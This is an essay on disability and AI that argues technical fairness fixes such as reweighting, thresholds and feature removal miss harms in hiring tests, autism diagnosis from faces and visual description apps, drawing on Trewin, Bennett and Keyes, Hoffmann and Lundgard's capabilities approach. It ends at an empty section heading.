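# Disability, AI and the limits of technical fairness fixes

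## Disability, ableism and what a technical fairness fix does

Machine-learning systems help decide who gets a job interview, how much public support a disabled person receives and whether a driverless car brakes for someone in the road. They learn patterns from many past examples and apply them to new cases. People who hardly appear in those examples, or whom earlier decision-makers turned away, can fare badly. When engineers find that a system treats one group worse than another, they usually try to close the gap by changing the data, the model or the cut-off score until the measured results for each group are closer. This is called a technical fairness fix.

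Since about 2018, disabled scholars, accessibility researchers and activists have argued that technical fairness fixes do too little for disabled people and sometimes harm them. Some want systems that disabled people can use from the start, others want authority over whether a system gets built at all, and a few of the earliest contributors thought better technical work would solve much of the problem. Most agree that disability is hard to capture in a single column of a dataset. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019), in *Disability, Bias, and AI*, put the number of disabled people at a billion, about 15% of humanity. Disability includes conditions as different as asthma, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, some of which come and go within a day.

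### What disability is

On the medical model, disability is a defect in a person, which doctors diagnose and treat. On the social model, barriers in people's surroundings and institutions disable them. If a wheelchair user cannot get into a library, the cause is the condition of her legs on the medical model and the library's steps on the social model. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British activist group, wrote an influential statement of the social view in 1976: "it is society which disables physically impaired people". The group used "impairment" for the bodily condition and "disability" for the exclusion that society adds to it.

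The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry describes two forms the exclusion can take. Disabled people may face discrimination as a minority, much as racial minorities do, and civil rights law is the natural remedy. Or there may be a mismatch between the range of human bodies and the narrower range that builders and institutions planned for, and the remedy is redesign. In AI, a model that has learned a recruiter's prejudice is an example of discrimination, while an online test that a blind applicant's screen reader cannot read is a mismatch, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

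Critics of the social model object that it plays down impairment, since chronic pain would still hurt in a perfectly designed city. Its defenders answer that they only reserve the word "disability" for exclusion and never denied that impairments matter. The World Health Organization's 2001 classification takes a middle position, defining disability as an interaction between health conditions and surroundings. A model of disability does not settle policy by itself. Surgery may sometimes be a person's most effective way to escape discrimination, whatever caused the disadvantage. So the fact that a piece of software rests on the medical model is not enough to show that nobody should use it.

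Many deaf people reject the label "disabled". They see themselves as a linguistic minority whose difficulties come from hearing people's unwillingness to learn sign language. A capital D in "Deaf" usually marks this identity.

Ableism means treating disabled people as lesser, or treating non-disabled bodies and minds as the standard. Even well-meaning inventors can do the second. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of gloves that translate sign language, which make Deaf people adapt to the hearing world while hearing people communicate as before.

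### Access, accommodation and disability justice

Accessibility means that disabled people can use a system or process, with or without assistive technology such as a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud. An accommodation is an individual change to a rule or process that lets a disabled person take part; British law calls this a "reasonable adjustment". Under *General comment No. 2* (2014), an official reading of the United Nations disability convention by the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, states owe accessibility to groups before any individual asks, and accommodation to an individual from the moment that person needs it.

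Cash machines show how accessibility and accommodation fit together. In a case against Hungary, the committee called on the state to ensure that blind people could use them, which is a matter of accessibility. A blind customer who does not read Braille may still be unable to use a Braille keypad, and can then claim an accommodation. A provider may not cite the burden of providing access as a reason for leaving it out, although existing barriers may be removed gradually. The duty to accommodate, however, ends where the burden becomes undue. AI adds a difficulty, because an accommodation usually begins with a request, and Newman-Griffis and colleagues point out that people may not know that a system is assessing them.

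Disability justice began as a criticism of the disability rights movement. In 2005 Patty Berne, Mia Mingus and Stacey Milbern, disabled activists of colour from radical movements that paid little attention to ableism, started to discuss what a "second wave" of disability rights would look like. That year Berne also founded Sins Invalid, a performance group in the San Francisco Bay Area, with the artist Leroy Moore, and Berne worked with it until their death in May 2025. Berne's *Disability Justice* (2015) credited the older movement with real gains in civil rights and independent living. But it criticised the movement for centring its leadership on white experience, putting people with mobility impairments first, and relying on litigation, which served people who could win rights through the law. Berne also said that rights can be "granted" and taken away, in an interview that The 19th (2025)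 recalled in its obituary.

Sins Invalid's *10 Principles of Disability Justice* begins with intersectionality, the idea that race, class, gender and immigration status shape what a disability means in a person's life. The framework gives leadership to the people an injustice affects most, ahead of academics and experts. It is anti-capitalist, on the view that a person's worth does not depend on output. Two principles call for alliances, one with other justice movements and the other among disabled people, including those with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities, whom political discussion tends to leave out. Wholeness means that disabled people are complete as they are, and sustainability means working at a pace people can keep up. Interdependence means meeting one another's needs without always turning to the state. Collective access means that a group shares responsibility for what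 its members need to take part, and nobody has to be ashamed of needing it. The last principle, collective liberation, aims to leave no body or mind behind.

Applied to AI, the disability justice framework calls for much more than equal scores. A fix to a hiring model may raise the share of disabled applicants who count as productive, but a disability justice activist would object to measuring people by their productivity. The framework also fits awkwardly with some of its allies' demands, since much of the AI debate is about laws and standards, which are state solutions. In 2015, Berne complained about people who attached the word "justice" to disability services and scholarship without changing the process or the goal. The same complaint could be made about much academic writing on AI. Newman-Griffis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully take a disability justice approach.

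### From a definition of disability to a prediction

Anyone who builds a system to assess disability has to decide what disability is, even if they do so only by choosing which column of a spreadsheet to use. To work out the consequences of this choice, Newman-Griffis and colleagues imagined two tools, one that gathers evidence for a benefits claim and one that helps patients and clinicians set priorities for care. They sketched a version of each tool for each of three models of disability: the medical model, the social model, and a relational model taken from the scholar Alison Kafer, in which people experience disability through their relationships and can share it as a political identity. The three versions of the benefits tool are as follows.

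| Model | Main records that the tool reads | What it looks for | How the assessor uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Medical records, application forms, expert assessments | Descriptions of impairments | To match the evidence to the legal criteria |
| Social | Assessments of daily activity, sensor data, the claimant's own account of barriers | Obstacles to work and daily life | To judge what the claimant needs in order to function in society |
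| Relational | Health and social service records, social work assessments, the claimant's own account of support | Gaps between the support a person has and the support they need | To judge whether money would help to fill the gap |

For a wheelchair user with a spinal cord injury, the medical model focuses on her diagnosis. The social model might focus on a neighbourhood where every entrance has stairs, and the relational model on the home help she never receives. The care tool's function also depends on the model. Under the medical model it tracks changes in her body, under the social model it suggests equipment or changes to her surroundings, and under the relational model it might put her in touch with other disabled people who have similar goals.

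The choice also affects the labels a model learns from. Physiotherapy records may group patients by how intensive a treatment the clinician thinks would help them. A model trained to predict these groups learns the clinician's judgement. If the label came from a questionnaire item on difficulty with activities around the home, the model would learn to predict that difficulty instead, which is closer to the social model of disability.

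The error measures usually used to assess fairness compare a system's output with its target, but they don't test whether the target is right. A woman with severe arthritis may struggle in any job that involves moving about, yet lack a diagnosis that meets the formal criteria. If a benefits tool based on the medical model of disability finds her ineligible, that counts as a correct result, so an audit of the tool's error rates would not reveal a problem for her or others in her position.

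These designs are thought experiments, and Newman-Griffis and colleagues knew of no existing tool with an explicitly relational design. Designers often have little choice. If a hospital's records hold nothing about patients' homes or jobs, nobody can build the social version until the hospital collects different information, and an agency that works on medical criteria may refuse to pay for it. Newman-Griffis and colleagues deny that AI is biased by nature, and their argument does not depend on that claim. They want disabled people to be involved, and paid, when a team decides what the system is for.

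### Group fairness and the usual fixes

Group fairness requires a chosen statistic to be equal, or nearly so, across groups. The simplest statistic is the pass rate, the number who pass divided by the number who apply. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), a statement by IBM accessibility researcher Shari Trewin, gives an example in which 1,000 people apply for a job, 50 of them disabled, and the employer wants a shortlist of 20. Disabled people make up 5% of the applicants, so equal pass rates would put one disabled person on the shortlist. The rule does not guarantee that the employer picks the best candidates from either group.

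Equal error rates require a test to wrongly fail the same share of applicants who could do the job in every group, and to wrongly pass the same share of those who could not. The well-known complaint against COMPAS, software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, was about errors of this kind. Trewin recounts that it was more likely to lead to a wrongful refusal of release for a Black person than for a white person. Equal error rates can conflict with equal pass rates. If a larger share of one group can do the job, any test that is better than chance and has equal error rates will pass a larger share of that group.

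Developers who find a disparity have four common ways to reduce it:

- They can collect more data from the group that the system serves badly. When researchers found that face-analysis systems made far more errors on Black women than on white men, IBM rebalanced its training data and, by Trewin's account, cut the disparity by an order of magnitude.
- They can reweight the data they already have, so that an error on a member of a small group costs the model more during training than an error on anyone else.
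- They can set separate thresholds, for instance a pass mark of 60 for one group and 50 for another.
- They can remove a feature, either the field that records disability or a proxy for it, such as an employment gap, which stands in for disability without naming it.

Removing the disability field is attractive because nobody has to disclose anything, but Trewin showed how it can fail. If five applicants use screen readers or magnifiers on a test that works poorly with these tools, their long response times may rule all five out, even though the employer does not know they are disabled. Removing the field also makes it hard for an auditor to tell whether the system discriminates.

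### A test with equal pass rates

Suppose an employer gives 1,000 applicants an online test in which a recorded voice reads the questions aloud, without captions. The results are as follows.

| Applicants | Number | Pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| Disabled, all | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Disabled, with conditions the test handles well | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Deaf | 40 | 2 | 5% |

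An auditor who compares disabled with non-disabled applicants finds that 50% of each group passed and reports no disparity. Nearly all of the 40 Deaf applicants failed, but enough of the other 60 disabled applicants passed to bring the group's rate up to 50%.

Error rates would be a better measure here because they would show the gap between disabled and non-disabled applicants. Suppose that half of each group could do the job, and that the test wrongly fails 90 of the 450 capable non-disabled applicants, or 20%. Of the Deaf applicants, 20 are capable, and since only two Deaf people passed, at least 18 of those 20 failed. Even if the test makes no mistakes about the other 30 capable disabled applicants, it wrongly fails at least 18 of the 50, or 36%. But to calculate these rates, the employer would have to know which rejected applicants could have done the job, and employers seldom find that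 out about people they never hired.

None of the four fixes adds captions to the recording. Deleting the field for deafness changes nothing, because the effect is already in the test score. A lower pass mark for all disabled applicants helps those who just missed the old one, but people who could not hear the questions probably missed it by a long way. A lower mark for Deaf applicants alone could bring their pass rate up to 50%, or 20 people, but those 20 would be chosen almost at random because their scores are such a poor measure of ability. With more data, or heavier weights on the data it has, a model might learn that a low score means little when the applicant is Deaf. That would help, but the employer still would not know whom to hire. Captions, or a signed version of the questions for those who prefer one, would give Deaf applicants scores that reflect their ability.

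Defenders of measurement can fairly reply that two out of forty is itself a measurement, and that an audit that broke the results down by type of disability would have found it. Trewin agreed in principle but doubted that this would work in practice. Applicants may not have disclosed their disabilities, employers in the United States are not allowed to ask about them beforehand, and there are too many possible subgroups to test, most of them too small. If three applicants are DeafBlind and all three fail, the pass rate is zero, but any three applicants who each had a 50% chance of passing would all fail one time in eight.

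She considered another approach, individual fairness, under which similar applicants should get similar results whether or not they are disabled. An auditor can check this without knowing who is disabled. But someone must first define "similar", and a definition that includes the time taken to finish the test would reintroduce the disadvantage.

### How the debate began

When Trewin published her statement in November 2018, there was already plenty of research on race and gender bias in AI, but she found that the literature had not explored disability discrimination. She argued that disability differs from other protected characteristics in its diversity. Machine learning works by finding patterns, and many disabled people are outliers in the data. Developers often discard outliers as noise. Even if they keep the data, there may be too few people with a given type and severity of disability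 for the system to find a pattern.

She also stressed the risk of disclosing a disability. In a field experiment that she cites, job applicants whose cover letters mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome got 26% fewer positive responses from employers, although neither was likely to affect their work in the job. People therefore have good reason to withhold the information that most fixes require. Her recommendations still stayed fairly close to engineering: include disabled people in design and testing, gather data from groups at risk, look for variables such as time taken, develop better methods for outliers, and document known limitations. At Microsoft Research, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) took a similar approach in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*. They considered where different types of AI might fail people with different types of disability, and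 proposed a programme of data gathering and testing.

On 28 March 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, held a workshop for disability scholars and AI developers with Microsoft and the university's Center for Disability Studies. Trewin took part, and the workshop led to a report by Whittaker and colleagues that November. The report opened with seven sets of questions. How can activists and scholars protect people who fall outside the norms built into AI systems? How can work on bias account for how race, class and gender change what disability means? What standard of "normal" does a given system enforce, and how does this harm those who do not fit? How can people challenge an automated diagnosis, or opt out before it happens? The others were about which anti-discrimination and accessibility laws could help, what campaigners for disability rights and for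 accountable AI could learn from each other, and which design practices and non-technical measures would give disabled people a future they want.

The report raises several objections to technical fixes. The usual methods sort people by a single variable, but disability changes with a person's surroundings and sometimes from hour to hour. Adding disability categories to a dataset may increase surveillance of the people in it, and the data may not be accurate. Workshop participants described online pieceworkers who labelled people as "disabled" essentially on a hunch. Disclosing an anxiety disorder had left one participant without a life insurance policy. Whittaker and colleagues concluded that work on AI bias must go "well beyond the technical" and that disabled people, with other affected communities, should set its priorities. They drew on existing research and the workshop discussion but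 did not test any fixes, so the report is stronger on what fixes leave out than on how much they achieve.

Others reached a similar view. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, argued that AI fairness for disabled people needs a fundamentally different approach because the law applies to disability differently than to other protected characteristics. Cynthia Bennett, another of the workshop's participants, had already questioned the goal of fairness itself. In *What is the Point of Fairness?*, Bennett and Keyes (2019) argued for justice instead, and counted Trewin's statement as one of only two notable earlier works on AI fairness and disability.

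## Diagnosing autism and describing the world by camera: the argument for justice over fairness

In *What is the Point of Fairness?*, Bennett and Keyes examine two uses of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images: diagnosing autism from pictures or video of a child, and telling blind people what is in front of a camera. Researchers present both as help for disabled people, so the case against fairness is harder to make here than for software that rejects job applicants. Bennett and Keyes argue that either tool could pass a fairness audit and still do harm. They want AI ethics to address justice, which for them means asking who holds power over whom and repairing past harm, if necessary by withholding a technology.

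### Four limits of fairness

Hoffmann (2019) argued in *Where fairness fails* that research on AI fairness had inherited the weaknesses of American anti-discrimination law. Bennett and Keyes take four limits of fairness from her work.

Developers try to raise a disadvantaged group without addressing the privileges that more powerful people keep. Suppose a system wrongly flags 5% of rich people and 5% of poor people. It is fair by the standard of equal error rates. But better-off people, as Hoffmann points out, are more likely to have the time and money to contest a wrong decision, so the same error rate does more damage to the poor.

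Traits must also be well defined, since comparing two groups requires knowing who belongs to each. Many disabled people do not disclose their disability, and some who are legally disabled do not consider themselves disabled. Hoffmann adds that institutions help to create the categories they use. For example, the "autistic" children in a dataset are those clinicians have diagnosed, and different clinicians would have diagnosed a different group.

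The third limit is that fairness work treats identities one at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined the term intersectionality, showed in 1989 that Black women were losing employment discrimination cases partly because courts compared them with Black men when the claim was about race and with white women when it was about sex. Neither comparison could reveal what happened to Black women in particular. Some computer scientists have responded with methods that check a model across a huge number of subgroups. Hoffmann calls this an improvement but says it still takes the categories as given and does not ask how institutions came to rank people by them.

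Finally, fairness research ties harm to particular goods, such as jobs and loans, but standards of what is normal affect people in every part of life. Hoffmann's example is a building without a ramp, which imposes a standard of mobility on everyone who has business there. A wheelchair user gains little from an equal share of job interviews if the interviews can only be reached by stairs.

One of the three items on Hoffmann's own list, missing from the list of four, is about blame. She says American courts came to require a culprit and a narrow chain of cause and effect, which kept them from addressing the surrounding conditions. AI researchers have likewise treated "bad data" and "bad algorithms" as the culprits. Bennett and Keyes similarly say that fairness work treats unfairness as a failure of implementation, but they are much harsher about that work as a whole. They call fairness "highly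 dangerous" as a centre for the debate on disability and AI, while Hoffmann denies that the limits are absolute and thinks that rights and resources may well belong in future solutions.

Her account also fits race and sex better than disability. The duty to provide accommodations already requires employers to change the workplace, whether or not anyone acted in bad faith.

### Autism diagnosis through each lens

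To build the kind of diagnostic system that Bennett and Keyes discuss, researchers train a model on the facial expressions of children already diagnosed with autism, how much emotion they show, and their repetitive movements. They then use it to look for the same signs in other children. The researchers say they want to shorten the delay before diagnosis.

A fairness critic would first look at who is in the data. Clinicians are less likely to recognise autism in girls, and diagnosis is also biased by race, class and place. A model that learns from existing diagnoses may repeat these biases and make them seem objective. A girl whose autism doesn't look like that of the white boys in the data might then be told that she cannot be autistic, and lose access to support. The obvious fix is to collect data from more girls and more children of colour.

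That fix can fail in a way an audit would not reveal. Suppose a district has 100 autistic boys and 100 autistic girls, and a model recognises 90% of the children clinicians have diagnosed but none of those they have missed.

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed by clinicians | 80 | 50 |
| Recognised by the model | 72 | 45 |
| Detection rate, if the clinicians' diagnoses are the answer key | 90% | 90% |
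| True detection rate | 72% | 45% |

An auditor who relies on the clinicians' diagnoses will report equal performance. Adding girls whom the same clinicians diagnosed would not help, because the girls they overlook would still be labeled not autistic. A better fix is to have specialists reassess a large sample of girls with the bias in mind, correct the labels, and retrain the model. This would be expensive, but it is still a technical fix, and a stronger one than the more diverse dataset that Bennett and Keyes consider and reject.

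Bennett and Keyes's objection from justice concerns the power to diagnose, so it would apply even to the improved model. Where institutions run on the medical model, a formal diagnosis decides whether other people take someone's account of themselves seriously. Diagnostic software reinforces the idea that the formal route is the only legitimate way to be autistic, and it adds technical authority to the doctor's medical authority, so the patient's own voice counts for even less. On this view, the software would do people an injustice as patients even if it treated autistic and non-autistic children identically. They also cite research that finds little validity in the diagnostic systems that computer vision researchers use as their baseline.

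Bennett and Keyes then question whether an earlier diagnosis is better. A diagnosis of autism is associated with cost, incapacity and risk. It has led to harmful therapies that try to change children's behaviour. Parents and carers have murdered autistic children, and others have excused these murders as "mercy killings". They conclude that software that diagnoses autism without regard to this context "might well be considered death too".

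The point about authority is persuasive however accurate the software is. The point about consequences is weaker, because stigma and bad therapies can also follow a diagnosis from a human clinician. They are a reason to object to diagnosis by camera only if it labels more children or gives the label more force. Either could happen, but Bennett and Keyes offer no evidence that either has. Nothing they cite supports a claim as strong as their comparison with death.

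### Retracted papers and a regulated device

Some of the research on diagnosing autism from photographs has since been retracted for more ordinary reasons. In late 2025, Springer Nature began retracting papers that had trained neural networks on a dataset of children's faces. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, the images came from websites about autism, and at least 90 publications cited some version of the dataset. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* put the publisher's retractions at 38. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers attached expressions of concern to 25 related articles, and Elsevier, PLOS and Wiley also took action, but several papers from other publishers remained available and unretracted.

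The dataset had two serious problems. The photographs showed children and came from public websites, which raised the problem of consent. The labels were also unreliable, because a photo on a website about autism does not prove that the child in it is autistic. The comparison photos came from elsewhere on the internet, and if the two sets differ in lighting, cropping or picture quality, a model can tell them apart without learning anything about autism. Medical Brief reported that Tim Kersjes, Springer Nature's head of research integrity, suggested that computer science journals may be less alert to ethics and privacy than journals of psychiatry or paediatrics. A journal of computational neuroscience also withdrew a paper on diagnosing autism from children's faces. The journal explained in its notice, *Retraction*, that the study's design could not justify its conclusions. The paper's authors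 did not agree.

A fairness audit could easily have missed these problems, because a model that had only learned to recognise which website a photo came from might do so equally well for boys and girls. But seeing them didn't require a theory of medical power either, since consent and sound labels are basic requirements of research. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes a similar complaint about hiring software. Vendors advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors check whether the products predict job performance. Tools should be tested for whether they work at all before they are tested for whether they work equally well for everyone.

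Regulated devices have better evidence. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a diagnostic aid from the company Cognoa for children aged 18 months to 5 years who already show signs of developmental delay. Unlike a program that classifies faces, its algorithm combines questionnaires for parents and clinicians with ratings that human analysts make from home videos. In a trial with 425 children, it gave a definite result for only about a third. About four in five of its positive results matched the specialists' diagnoses, as did nearly all of its negative ones. The device supports a clinician's judgement rather than replacing it. If it lets family doctors diagnose children who would otherwise wait for a specialist, it shifts some authority from specialists to family doctors, but none to autistic people.

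Researchers have made little effort to find out what autistic people want from such tools. *Contribution of artificial intelligence research to the development of inclusive applications*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, found that predictive and diagnostic uses dominate AI research on disability and health, and that disabled people play only a marginal part in that research. Many autistic communities accept people who identify as autistic without a formal diagnosis, which is consistent with the complaint about the formal process.

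*Automating Misrecognition* provides broader evidence on automated decisions about disabled people. It reports on discussion groups with disabled people and four more with people who were not disabled. The disabled participants insisted that a just system must recognise their distinctive experience and knowledge, whatever technology it uses. This hardly came up in the other four groups. The groups were not about autism diagnosis, and discussion groups cannot show how common a view is. But they do suggest that concern about whose knowledge counts is not confined to academics, and that putting a human clinician back in charge would not be enough if the clinician did not listen.

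### Visual description through each lens

Software that describes surroundings seems to put the disabled person in control, since a blind user decides where to point the camera. By 2019, researchers had built systems that name objects and scenes, recognise the person a user is talking to, and convey the emotion in someone's face, and Microsoft had released Seeing AI, an app that describes the world aloud.

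Developers built object recognition largely around white, Western, middle-class homes, and it often fails on common household items found in poorer or non-Western ones. Blind people in those homes therefore get a worse service. The usual fairness fix, adding pictures from more homes, should help them directly. Bennett and Keyes accept that the bias is real but worry about this fix, because software that recognises more kinds of people is also better at surveillance, and the benefit to blind users may become an excuse for building it.

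They make three further criticisms from the standpoint of justice. First, white cane users interpret what the cane touches themselves, whereas apps do much of the interpreting in expensive commercial software whose workings are hidden, and people tend to defer to technology even when other information contradicts it. Second, the apps treat vision as the superior sense. Accessibility researchers praise the ways blind people make sense of the world through touch and hearing, but put less effort into technology that would train or support those skills. Third, a system that identifies people entering a room for a blind woman could also identify them for the police, and anyone who objects to the surveillance may be shamed for obstructing help for disabled people.

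The comparison with a cane favours Bennett and Keyes's argument because a cane is well suited to finding a kerb. For reading a letter from the bank, the alternative to an app may be a neighbour, who, like the app, interprets for the user, and who also learns the user's business. An app could give a blind person more control over that task. The objection that the user cedes judgement to the software is strongest where a mistake is dangerous and the user cannot catch it independently, as with a medicine label.

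Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, provide some support for this. They reviewed 76 publications and catalogued 175 instances of harm. They started from an existing list of algorithmic harms and had to add three that were specific to disability. First, people with sensory disabilities may be unable to verify what a system tells them. Second, systems lend legitimacy to the medical model. Third, organisations rush people into new assistive technology to meet their accommodation duties cheaply, which can undermine the support people already have. But the review also found that harms of poor service were especially prevalent, and technical work can reduce many of those. The review counted harms that researchers had described, including theoretical ones, so its figures do not show how often each harm happens to people.

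### The argument in six steps

Bennett and Keyes do not number their premises, but their argument can take this form:

1. Technical fairness fixes change a system's data, model or thresholds, and leave its purpose and ownership as they were.
2. Some of the serious harms of camera diagnosis and visual description come from the purpose and ownership of the systems.
3. So those harms would remain even if the systems worked equally well for every group.
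4. When people make fairness the goal, they draw attention away from those harms and strengthen the institutions responsible.
5. A concern with justice would bring the harms to light and help people to deal with them.
6. So work on disability and AI should centre on justice instead of fairness.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and anyone who uses "fairness" more broadly can reject it. Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, propose a notion of fairness that includes structural inequality, and hold that it may sometimes be necessary not to deploy a system. If fairness means that, much of the dispute is about a word. But the audits that companies commission use the narrow sense, so the criticism still applies to them.

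Narayanan has a useful test for premise 2. He asks whether the use of COMPAS, the reoffending software, would have been just if nobody had found a racial disparity in its errors. People would still disagree about whether a state may lock someone up for a crime they have not yet committed. Likewise, if a camera recognised autistic girls as reliably as boys, parents would still need to know what happens to a child after a positive result, and whether they may refuse the assessment. Premise 2 holds for authority and for unverifiable descriptions, but its claim about the harm of early diagnosis needs evidence that Bennett and Keyes do not supply.

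Step 3 follows from the first two, but it shows only that fairness fixes are not enough, so one can accept the argument and still keep the fairness audit. Tilmes argues for roughly this position in *Disability, Fairness, and Algorithmic Bias in AI Recruitment* (2022). He grants that fair machine learning can reduce certain disparities. But the usual methods oversimplify how disability varies, both between people and within one person's life, and they remove context, which makes disability look like a defect in the individual. Tilmes therefore adds a disability justice approach, which starts from disabled people's experience and examines the norms behind the bias. Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues heard something similar from 19 disabled people, who felt that AI hiring interviews are built around non-disabled norms.

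Bennett and Keyes need premise 4 to get from "not enough" to "highly dangerous". Some evidence supports it. Narayanan says the hiring vendors' bias audits also won them good publicity, and he calls algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage" because employers use the software itself to avoid fixing a broken hiring process. Other examples count against it. Amazon scrapped an entire CV-screening program after finding that it was biased against women, and police in Britain changed a risk assessment tool because of concern that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Narayanan says the general claim, that small improvements prevent deeper reform, is hard to test.

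So premise 4 is true of some companies but unproven as a general rule. Without it, the argument supports the weaker conclusion that people who work on disability and AI should ask about purpose and power before error rates, and should not treat a good audit as permission to proceed. That is still a substantial demand, and few of the researchers who trained models on the autism photographs can have met it.

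### Support, usefulness and vagueness

The most practical objection to the autism case is that a diagnosis can give access to support. Bennett and Keyes partly concede this when they object that biased software would keep some autistic children out of the support system. They can reply that institutions chose to make support depend on a diagnosis and could make it depend on need instead, as would a benefits tool built on the social model, like the one Newman-Griffis and colleagues imagined. But families already on a waiting list need support before the rules change.

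Some of the conflict goes away if clinics use a positive result to move a child up the queue for a specialist but never use a negative result to refuse an assessment. Parents could also decline the software without losing their place. Girls whom the model misses would then be no worse off than before, provided that the extra positive results did not push them further down the list. To guarantee that, clinics would have to pay for more specialist time. This arrangement responds to the justice critic's concern about gatekeeping and keeps the tool, but it leaves the authority to diagnose with doctors.

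Many blind people use and value visual description apps, and Bennett and Keyes acknowledge that assistive technology has improved some disabled people's lives, if only incrementally. It would be hard for them to justify withholding such an app, because disability justice gives the lead to those most affected. They have two answers. First, people can choose only among the products that exist, and a blind person who likes an app might have preferred better tools for touch or hearing if anyone had funded them. Second, the app also affects the people in front of the camera, so blind users' approval does not settle whether it should identify strangers by their faces, even though they are the best judges of whether it is useful to them.

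The last objection is that "justice" is too vague for an engineer. A team choosing between two models can compare their error rates by group. Bennett and Keyes tell the team to examine the social structures it takes part in and to centre multiply marginalised disabled people, but the team cannot choose a model from that advice alone. A partial answer is that the most important decision may be whether to build either model, which error rates do not settle. *The promise and peril of AI for disability health equity*, a later review of AI in disability health care, is a little more specific. It recommends judging a system by its clinical accuracy and by whether it promotes independence, participation and accessibility, though an engineer would still want to know how to measure those last three.

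### Resources or capabilities

Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, draws on an old dispute in philosophy to address that problem. Any principle for sharing things out has a measure, which is what to share, and a rule, which is how to share it. In "equal accuracy for all groups", accuracy is the measure and equality is the rule. AI researchers have argued at length about the rule, but Lundgard thinks they may have the wrong measure.

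Many of them borrow from John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971. Rawls measured how well off people are by what he called primary goods, which include income, wealth, rights, liberties and opportunities. His difference principle allows inequalities only if they most benefit those who have least. He set disability aside as a hard case to deal with later, arguing that it leads us to think of "people distant from us whose fate arouses pity and anxiety".

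In a 1979 lecture, the economist Amartya Sen objected that the same resources do different things for different people. A train ticket is worth little to a wheelchair user if the station has no ramp. Sen proposed measuring capabilities, which are people's real opportunities to do and be what they value, such as getting to work or talking with friends. Lundgard argues against keeping the resource measure and giving disabled people a larger share, because the extra money may not cover the necessary changes, an employer may refuse to make them, and such payments can suggest that disabled people are objects of pity.

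Anyone can check resources, which is a great advantage in a measure of justice. Lundgard says such a measure should be sensitive to differences between people and their circumstances, and public, so that people can understand it and verify the result. Income is a single number that officials can look up and rank, so it is easy to verify but not very sensitive to those differences. The same is true of a model's accuracy. Capabilities do well on sensitivity, but there are several of them, so it may be unclear whether someone who is better off in one respect and worse off in another is better off overall.

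One of Lundgard's two examples is a hiring platform that sends more application tests to disabled candidates to make up for past discrimination. If the tests don't work with screen readers, blind candidates receive a resource they can't use. In the other example, researchers working on predictive text treated accuracy as a resource and used Rawls's difference principle to share it more fairly with speakers of African-American English. Some speakers might welcome better predictions, but others might find it insulting when a phone company's software imitates their dialect. The researchers' human participants were anonymous online workers who had to answer as if they spoke the dialect, and nobody asked actual speakers what they wanted.

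Lundgard does not conclude that Rawls was wrong. AI researchers had taken one principle from Rawls's larger theory and applied it to a messaging app, skipping the principles about basic liberties and equal opportunity that Rawls put before it. Rawls's defenders also argue that social programmes can compensate for whatever a resource measure leaves out.

As an alternative, Lundgard adapts a five-step procedure from earlier work on capabilities:

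1. Together with the people whom the system affects, choose the capabilities that matter.
2. Choose an indicator for each one, such as a number, a rating or written testimony.
3. If it makes sense to do so, convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Combine the results, for instance by averaging them.
5. Redesign and re-evaluate the system until everyone reaches a baseline, and then raise the baseline.

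Suppose that blind users of a description app choose three capabilities, and that two groups of users get the following scores.

| Capability | Users in well-off homes | Users in poorer homes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a letter in private | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Finding an object at home | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Checking whether a description is right | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.57 |

A fairness auditor who compares the two groups will notice the gap in finding objects, and more varied training pictures may close it. The auditor will find no gap in checking descriptions, because both groups do equally badly. Bennett and Keyes say fairness cannot reveal this kind of harm. A comparison with sighted users would reveal it, but only if someone thought to measure the ability to check descriptions, which is more likely when blind people choose what to measure.

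The example also shows a weakness in the fourth step. With a baseline of 0.5, both groups pass on their average across capabilities, although neither can tell when the app is wrong. The average hides this problem, just as the overall pass rate for disabled applicants hid the failure of the Deaf applicants. The remedy, which an engineer could apply, is to require the baseline for each capability separately. The app would then fail until users had a way to check a description, perhaps by taking a second photo from another angle or making a quick call to a sighted person.

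Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works for a machine-learning system, and Lundgard's own lists of capabilities for the two examples are hypothetical. The idea has been used elsewhere, most prominently in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Lundgard discusses several difficulties. Consultation is slow and costly, though a rich industry can afford it. People may undervalue something they have never been able to do. A company that controls the process can also run it just for show. Participants may decide that a system should not exist, but the procedure itself gives them no power to stop it.

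Autism diagnosis would be a severe test of Lundgard's approach. The people most affected are small children, who cannot take part. Parents might care most about getting help at school, while autistic adults who went through behavioural therapy as children might care most about being able to refuse treatment. Lundgard's first step requires these two groups to agree on a list, and capability theorists have no settled method for handling disagreement.

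## A wheelchair user who travels backwards: when more data does not help

Bennett and Keyes argue that a system can be equally accurate for everyone and still be unjust. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, doubts that equal accuracy is achievable. She thinks AI that learns from huge datasets will keep failing people who are far from average, even if the data include plenty of disabled people. For years she has used the same example, a friend who travels backwards in a wheelchair.

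### The test

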